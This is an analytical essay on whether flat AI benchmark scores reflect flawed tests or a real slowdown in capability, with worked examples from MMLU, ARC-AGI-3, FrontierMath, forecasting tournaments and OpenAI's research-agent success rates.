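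Any trend checked at evenly spaced dates will outlast the rule's median during the first half of its life and fall short of it during the second, so being right half the time is no evidence for the rule. METR's trend, for example, began in 2019 with a doubling time of about seven months and changed in 2024. Someone applying the rule in 2020 or 2021 would have expected the trend to end too early, and someone applying it in 2022 or 2023 would have expected the trend to end too late. The rule depends on today being a random moment in the trend's life, but people may be more likely to ask when a trend will end once they can already see a limit ahead.

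The rule can give impossible forecasts for a bounded score. The raw scores of 30, 45 and 60% had been rising in a straight line for one year, and that line reaches 100% after another 16 months. The rule gives the trend a 43% chance of lasting longer than that, even though the score cannot exceed 100%. A forecaster should apply the rule only on a scale where the trend can continue, and only after taking known limits into account. Alexander likewise prefers a model of the underlying process where one exists.

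The rule also doesn't predict what replaces the old trend. METR's trend ended in 2024 by speeding up, and The Indian Express reported a speed-up on Anthropic's capability index too. Alexander's 22% therefore includes accelerations, so under his assumptions the chance of a plateau within two years must be lower than 22%. To test the rule properly, researchers would have to collect many trends without knowing how they ended, pick a random date in each, and check whether about half lasted at least as long after that date as before it.

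### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters who weigh many kinds of evidence could in principle do better than any of these formulas, but professional forecasters in one contest underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt's group began the contest in August 2021 and asked for predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks in June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, where the best score at the time of the forecasts was 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual best scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of their forecasts. Progress on recognising images altered to fool the system was slower than they expected.

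The MATH result appeared on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, the same forecast would have looked far more accurate, which is another effect of records rising in steps.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for June 2023. The MATH record had been rising by about 2.9 points a month, and continuing at that rate would have given 85.1%. Because large early gains on other benchmarks had usually been followed by slower ones, he assumed 60% of that rate, which gave 71%. His final forecast also drew on possible technical improvements and other people's forecasts. According to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast for that benchmark.

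The logit method would have done worse than the straight line here. The rise from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months is a gain of 2.6 logits, and another year at that pace would bring the score to 89%. Nearly all of the earlier gain came from a single system, Google's Minerva, so the fitted slope reflected one jump rather than a steady trend. Using logits keeps forecasts between 0% and 100%, but it can't compensate for data with too few independent advances.

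A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 experts and superforecasters, people with strong records on many kinds of forecasting question. For MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, superforecasters gave the eventual outcomes probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, which also covered subjects such as climate and weapons, individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't clearly beat the program.

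Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Converting the median forecasts to logits shows how much improvement they implied. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results for o3, which OpenAI announced around the time of the survey.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain (logits) | Actual gain (logits) |
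| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.53 | 2.10 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.11 | 2.14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.06 | 0.51 |

The forecasters were too optimistic only about SWE-bench Verified. Some had expected the test to be nearly saturated, at around 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, but OpenAI's later audit implies a ceiling of 83.6%. With that ceiling, the median forecast of 88% was out of reach without memorised answers and the actual gain was 1.6 logits instead of 0.51, so the forecasters may have been wrong about the test rather than the models.

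On a fifth benchmark, RE-Bench, the median forecast of 1.1 was close to the result of 1.13. But some people, apparently without checking the ceiling, predicted scores above 1.82, which Epoch calculated as the highest possible average.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was again too cautious in a survey at the end of 2025. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

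A reader's comment on that article notes that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 is 15 to 58%, which barely excludes the forecast of 14%. A model with a 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the forecast was for the best score of any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The panel probably did underestimate progress, but we can't tell by how much from a test on which each problem is worth almost 7 points.

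## Deciding what a plateau means

A score can stop rising because of the test or because of the models, and the curve alone can't show which. In the first section, a test with wrong answer keys and a real slowdown produced the same five scores. The checks below use evidence from outside the curve and are ordered roughly from least to most work.

| Check | Result that suggests the test is the cause | Result that favours a real slowdown |
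| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the score near the test's real limits? | It is within a few points of the audited ceiling, or barely above the floor | It has stalled well inside both limits |
| Do the remaining failures survive inspection? | Reviewers find wrong answer keys, unclear questions or faulty graders | Reviewers agree that the questions are sound and the answers wrong |
| Do models differ by more than sampling error? | The test is too small to detect a normal gain | The test could have detected a normal gain, and there was none |
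| Are harder tests of the same skill still rising? | Yes | No |
| Are measures without an upper limit also flat? | No | Yes |
| Did the test set, tools or budget change? | The questions got harder, or the models had fewer tools or less computing power | Nothing changed, or the budget grew and the score still didn't rise |

On the first three checks, a result in the middle column means that the flat scores would have looked much the same whether progress slowed or continued, so they are evidence for neither. The checks also affect one another. For example, the audit of SWE-bench Verified lowered the test's ceiling to within 3 points of the best score, which changed the answer to the first check.

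A plateau that passes the first three checks may still not reflect a slowdown. In the first section's example, scores on a sound test with one cluster of easy questions and another of hard ones stalled near 50% while capability rose steadily. An analyst could have discovered the gap only by using another test or a measure without an upper limit. If harder tests of a skill are flat but broad measures keep rising, the slowdown is probably real but confined to that skill.

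### Measuring the gap between the leading models

A flat score is evidence of a slowdown only if the test could have detected normal progress. If two models each score 50% on 200 independent questions, the standard error of the difference is 5 points. If earlier models gained 10 points every half-year, a gain of zero over the latest half-year is two standard errors below normal, which is moderate evidence that something changed. If the usual gain was 3 points, a gain of zero is only 0.6 standard errors below normal, which is very weak evidence of a change.

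*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* turns the separation between models into a number, the saturation index. If s₁ is the best model's score, s₅ the fifth-best model's score and n the number of questions, then

noise = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n),

R = (s₁ − s₅)/noise,

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the five scores are bunched together relative to the noise, and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The usual formula for the noise divides by n, but the paper divides by √n so that the largest tests don't have almost no noise. The paper classes an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which means the gap between the first and fifth models is less than about 0.6 times the noise.

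The choice of √n has a large effect, as these invented scores show:

| Best score | Fifth-best score | Questions | Index with √n | Index with n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 85% | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 97% | 95% | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 38% | 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 100 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the 2-point gap is more than twice the usual standard error, so the test still separates the best model from the fifth, yet the paper's formula rates the test as highly saturated. The paper also tried other settings. These ranked the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92 between the results using √n and those using n, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five.

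The last two rows show why the index can't replace the first check. The index uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so it is also high when the leading models are stuck together at 40%, or near zero. The paper calls this stagnation and reserves "saturation" for models bunched near the ceiling, but notes that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice.

Using its default settings, the paper found an index of at least 0.7 on 29 of 60 text benchmarks, and of at least 0.9 on 14 of those. The share at or above 0.7 was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the formula accounts for test size. If the test in the second row had 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, the same scores would give an index of 0.72 instead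 of 0.85.

The paper also concludes that keeping the questions private gives no protection against saturation, but it compares only 4 private benchmarks with 56 public ones. Even if none of the four had been saturated, luck alone would produce that result about 6% of the time, so the study could hardly have detected protection if it existed. Privacy can still be worthwhile because it makes memorising the answers harder. The data suggest that a private test can saturate too, as one would expect if models really get better at the task.

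### Evidence in the answers to solved questions

If a test is saturated and nobody has built a harder one, the analyst can still examine how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, introduced in the first section, tried this on past models in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. It grouped the models by half-year of release and counted a question as solved if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. A language model then compared pairs of correct answers from different models. The study used older models of known capability to convert these comparisons into capability estimates for newer models, and checked the estimates against results on harder questions.

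For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the scores on solved questions. The study reports this as a 5.3-fold reduction, but in units of capability the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 to 0.5. The baseline was also easy to beat. Every model had a perfect score on the solved questions, so the baseline could only give each new model the average capability of the old ones. A forecaster who assumed that new models would be better than old ones might also have beaten it.

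The comparisons had the lowest error in all four fields, but the advantage over the baseline was statistically significant only in programming and cybersecurity. In science and mathematics, where the study could also test older models, the method did not improve on the baseline in four of ten periods.

The method's worst failure came in early 2025, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its squared error for mathematics ability was 6.20 across five such models, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models released in the same half-year. It placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Removing the written reasoning from their answers cut the error to 3.37, so the extra text accounted for only part of the error.

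This failure matters for interpreting plateaus because it came when capability was rising unusually fast. An analyst who relied on the method in early 2025 would have missed much of the jump and might have reported a slowdown. The method is more useful for comparing models of a familiar kind. Developers of closed models often hide their models' reasoning, but the comparisons still beat the baseline without it on all six closed models the study tested in programming.

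### MMLU in April 2024

In April 2024, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed Ethan Mollick's claim that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, Marcus pointed out that the study behind the claim measured efficiency rather than capability. The study found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months.

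Marcus plotted the MMLU scores of OpenAI's models. They had jumped to roughly 54% with GPT-3 and 85% with GPT-4, but thirteen months later GPT-4 Turbo scored only about 87%. He took this as tentative evidence of diminishing returns. He acknowledged the objection that scores can't pass 100% and that the practical ceiling might be 95%, but his "gut sense" was that the models hadn't reached it.

One reply was to compare odds instead of percentages. A rise from 87% to 93% would about double the odds of a correct answer, from 6.7 to 13.3. But the step Marcus was discussing, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, is still small on this scale. The odds rose almost fivefold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, from 1.17 to 5.7, and then by less than a fifth, to 6.7, with GPT-4 Turbo.

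After correcting for MMLU's floor of 25% and audited ceiling of 93.5%, the gains are 2.3 logits from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 0.3 from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The first gain took almost three years and the second about a year, so the pace fell from about 0.8 logits a year to 0.3. Even with a ceiling of 90%, the later pace would be about half the earlier one. Sampling error can't explain the difference either, because MMLU has about 14,000 questions. OpenAI's leading model did improve more slowly on this test during that year.

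Marcus also wanted a test with more room for improvement, so he chose Connections, a word puzzle in *The New York Times*. He thought bright people could score above 90% on it and models scored far lower. The pattern was similar, with a large gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. He also noted that five to seven models had roughly caught up with GPT-4, but none was clearly ahead.

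He ran several of the right checks, and his reading was defensible as a description of the previous year, but it failed as a forecast. Ho and colleagues later estimated that progress sped up in the month he posted, and METR's time horizon grew tenfold between GPT-4 and o1, which was released that December.

Marcus later declared in *CONFIRMED* that his claim had proved correct. He cited the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that more chips were no longer producing the same improvements, and a report that OpenAI's next model showed a slowdown. His claim has some merit if it is about one method. On Epoch AI's index, models without reasoning improved less than half as fast as reasoning models. Developers had found another way to improve their models, which no MMLU chart from April 2024 could have shown in advance.

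### A plateau at the floor: ARC-AGI-3

Scores can also look flat because a test is too hard. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small interactive environments whose rules it has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, reported a best score of 0.5% when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test).

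A score near zero can hide steady progress. On a test with a slope of 0.21 per ECI point, the value for the original ARC-AGI, a model 35 points below the test's difficulty would score 0.06%, and one 25 points below would score 0.5%. That gain of 10 ECI points is more than eight months of progress at the usual rate, but both scores would look like zero on a chart. A presentation of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* gives the original ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that ended after a breakthrough.

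The last row of the earlier table shows that the saturation index would not have helped in March. The first check gives the right warning, because models that score almost zero are still below the range the test can measure.

The surge that followed took scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. On a test with a slope of 0.21, that rise would require a gain of about 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or two years of progress at the usual rate. But the ECI didn't jump to match, and rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. ARC-AGI-3 may have a much steeper slope than its predecessor, or developers may have made unusual progress on this kind of task. Both the plateau and the surge were mostly specific to the test, so neither is a good guide to the pace of AI in general.

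The choice of harness also made a large difference. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% on another of the foundation's harnesses, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing a model's working context. The gap between the two harnesses is 6.4 logits, larger than the 5.8-logit rise on the standard one between March and September. OpenAI had also reported that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score, one that keeps the model's earlier reasoning and one that compresses a long history. An analyst who compared the 0.5% from March with the 99.9% from September would credit the model with improvements that came partly from the software around it. Conversely, if the foundation had moved from the more helpful harness to the plain one between two releases, a better model could have scored lower than its predecessor.

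### FrontierMath Tier 4 after its rise

The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI corrected the problems in between, and GPT-5.5's scores on both versions, as Digital Applied reported them, allow a rough division of the rise:

| Stage | Change in score | Gain (logits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
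| Best model of July 2025 to GPT-5.5, old problems | 5% to 35% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5, old problems to corrected problems | 35% to 72.5% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems | 72.5% to 97.6% | 2.7 |

About a quarter of the rise in logits therefore came from repairing the test. The rest is still a very large gain for 14 months, although the size of the last step is imprecise because it ends close to the ceiling.

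If Epoch had left the faulty problems in place, the test could have produced a convincing false plateau. The maximum possible score on the old version was about 62%, so Astra and its successors would probably have stalled near there. Anyone who believed the maximum was 100% could have concluded that AI had reached its limit in research-level mathematics, especially since mathematicians had reviewed the problems before launch.

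The best score on this tier can rise by at most one problem, so from now on it will be flat whatever happens to capability. QbitAI reports that Astra has also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch has declared the tier saturated. At least one model has therefore solved each problem, and the remaining failures come from inconsistency rather than from problems that no model can solve.

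Evidence of progress on mathematics harder than the test has to come from other sources. OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof that settles the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. If results like this hold up, they suggest that ability hasn't stopped at the level of the test. But they are selected successes, and without a list of the problems that the same system tried and failed to solve, nobody can use them to calculate a success rate or measure a trend.

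### Research tasks inside OpenAI

A stronger candidate for real stagnation comes from a chart in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. Naam analysed the chart in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026). It shows how often agents completed research tasks with and without human help, grouped by how long a person would need. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

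From these results, Naam estimated that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes over January to July as a whole, with a similar figure for July alone. He contrasted this with METR's estimate of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview at the same success rate, and with the roughly four hours he would have expected for GPT-5.6 Sol by extrapolating from Epoch's index. He acknowledged that the tasks were different, but thought the gap was too large for that to explain all of it.

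The gap in level and the lack of growth are separate claims, and only the second would be a plateau. If the horizon had doubled every four months, July's value would have been about 1.7 times the value in the middle of the period, or 25 minutes instead of 15. A July result close to the whole-period estimate therefore looks like evidence of stagnation. However, researchers used agents much more as the year went on. If the whole-period estimate counted every task equally, most of its data would come from the later months, and July would resemble the average even if the horizon had been growing.

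OpenAI's own account was more positive. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reported the company as saying that agents were succeeding more often on harder and longer tasks than at the start of the year, though tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help more than half the time. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November 2026, showed that the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

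In October, agents therefore did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long. At those success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. This looks incompatible with a flat horizon, but both can be true. Suppose the logit of the success rate falls in a straight line with each doubling of task length, as in METR's formula. Drawing that line through the two groups of tasks, placed at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives these horizons:

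| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.6 times |

The 80% horizon barely moves because agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which made the curve less steep. Someone who needs reliable agents for small jobs would see a plateau, while someone who hands over long jobs and checks the results would see rapid progress. The 80% row is the least certain because it is extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes.

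Some of the failures may be due to ambiguous or impossible tasks, or to broken tools, rather than to the agents. In a November follow-up, Naam raised OpenAI's 80% horizon to allow for such cases and still got only 16 minutes, with about 9 minutes for a similar chart from Google. The allowance could affect growth more than the level. If a tenth of the tasks in each month had been impossible, the calculation above would put the 80% horizon on the remaining tasks at 15 minutes in March and 26 in October, a rise of 70%. Outsiders can't inspect the failures to determine how many were the agents' fault.

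The mix of tasks is another difficulty, because OpenAI's researchers choose what to give the agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that they were assigning more complex and longer-running work, which could hold down success rates while agents improved. A change in the mix could also raise success rates. In the November report, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks writing code for running finished models. If these were the only two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

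The median researcher's use of agents also grew, from more than $600 a day in mid-August to $2,400 a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. This wouldn't affect the success rate if researchers were only running more tasks. But if they were spending more on each task, part of the rise since March came from the extra spending instead of better models, and a flat 80% horizon would be stronger evidence of a problem with reliability.

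Broader measures show no sign of a general slowdown at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news article on the November report, says that OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 in Epoch's own estimate. The best case for stagnation is therefore only that agents may not have become much more reliable on short research tasks, even as they became more capable overall.

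Naam's larger argument is about whether AI could soon improve itself without people. Reliability matters a great deal for this, because such a system would have to complete many tasks in a row. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the opposing evidence. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for most of a recent acceleration in the company's progress, perhaps 80% of it. This estimate is hard for others to check because it relies partly on data that the public can't see. It is also compatible with Naam's figures, because agents that fail often can still save researchers a lot of time.

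Naam also points out that in a chart from Anthropic, the company's AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none entirely on its own. Like the ARC-AGI-3 scores in March, a count of zero shows that the agents haven't reached a threshold but not how far below it they are. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI research to follow mathematics, where models went in about three years from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to a claimed solution of a famous open problem. His argument relies on analogy, and research may lack the quick, certain checking of answers that helped in mathematics.

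OpenAI could settle much of this by keeping a fixed sample of research tasks from March, removing any that reviewers consider impossible, and running each new agent on the rest with the same tools and budget. If the 80% horizon stayed flat on those tasks, changes in the tasks researchers assign could not explain the plateau.
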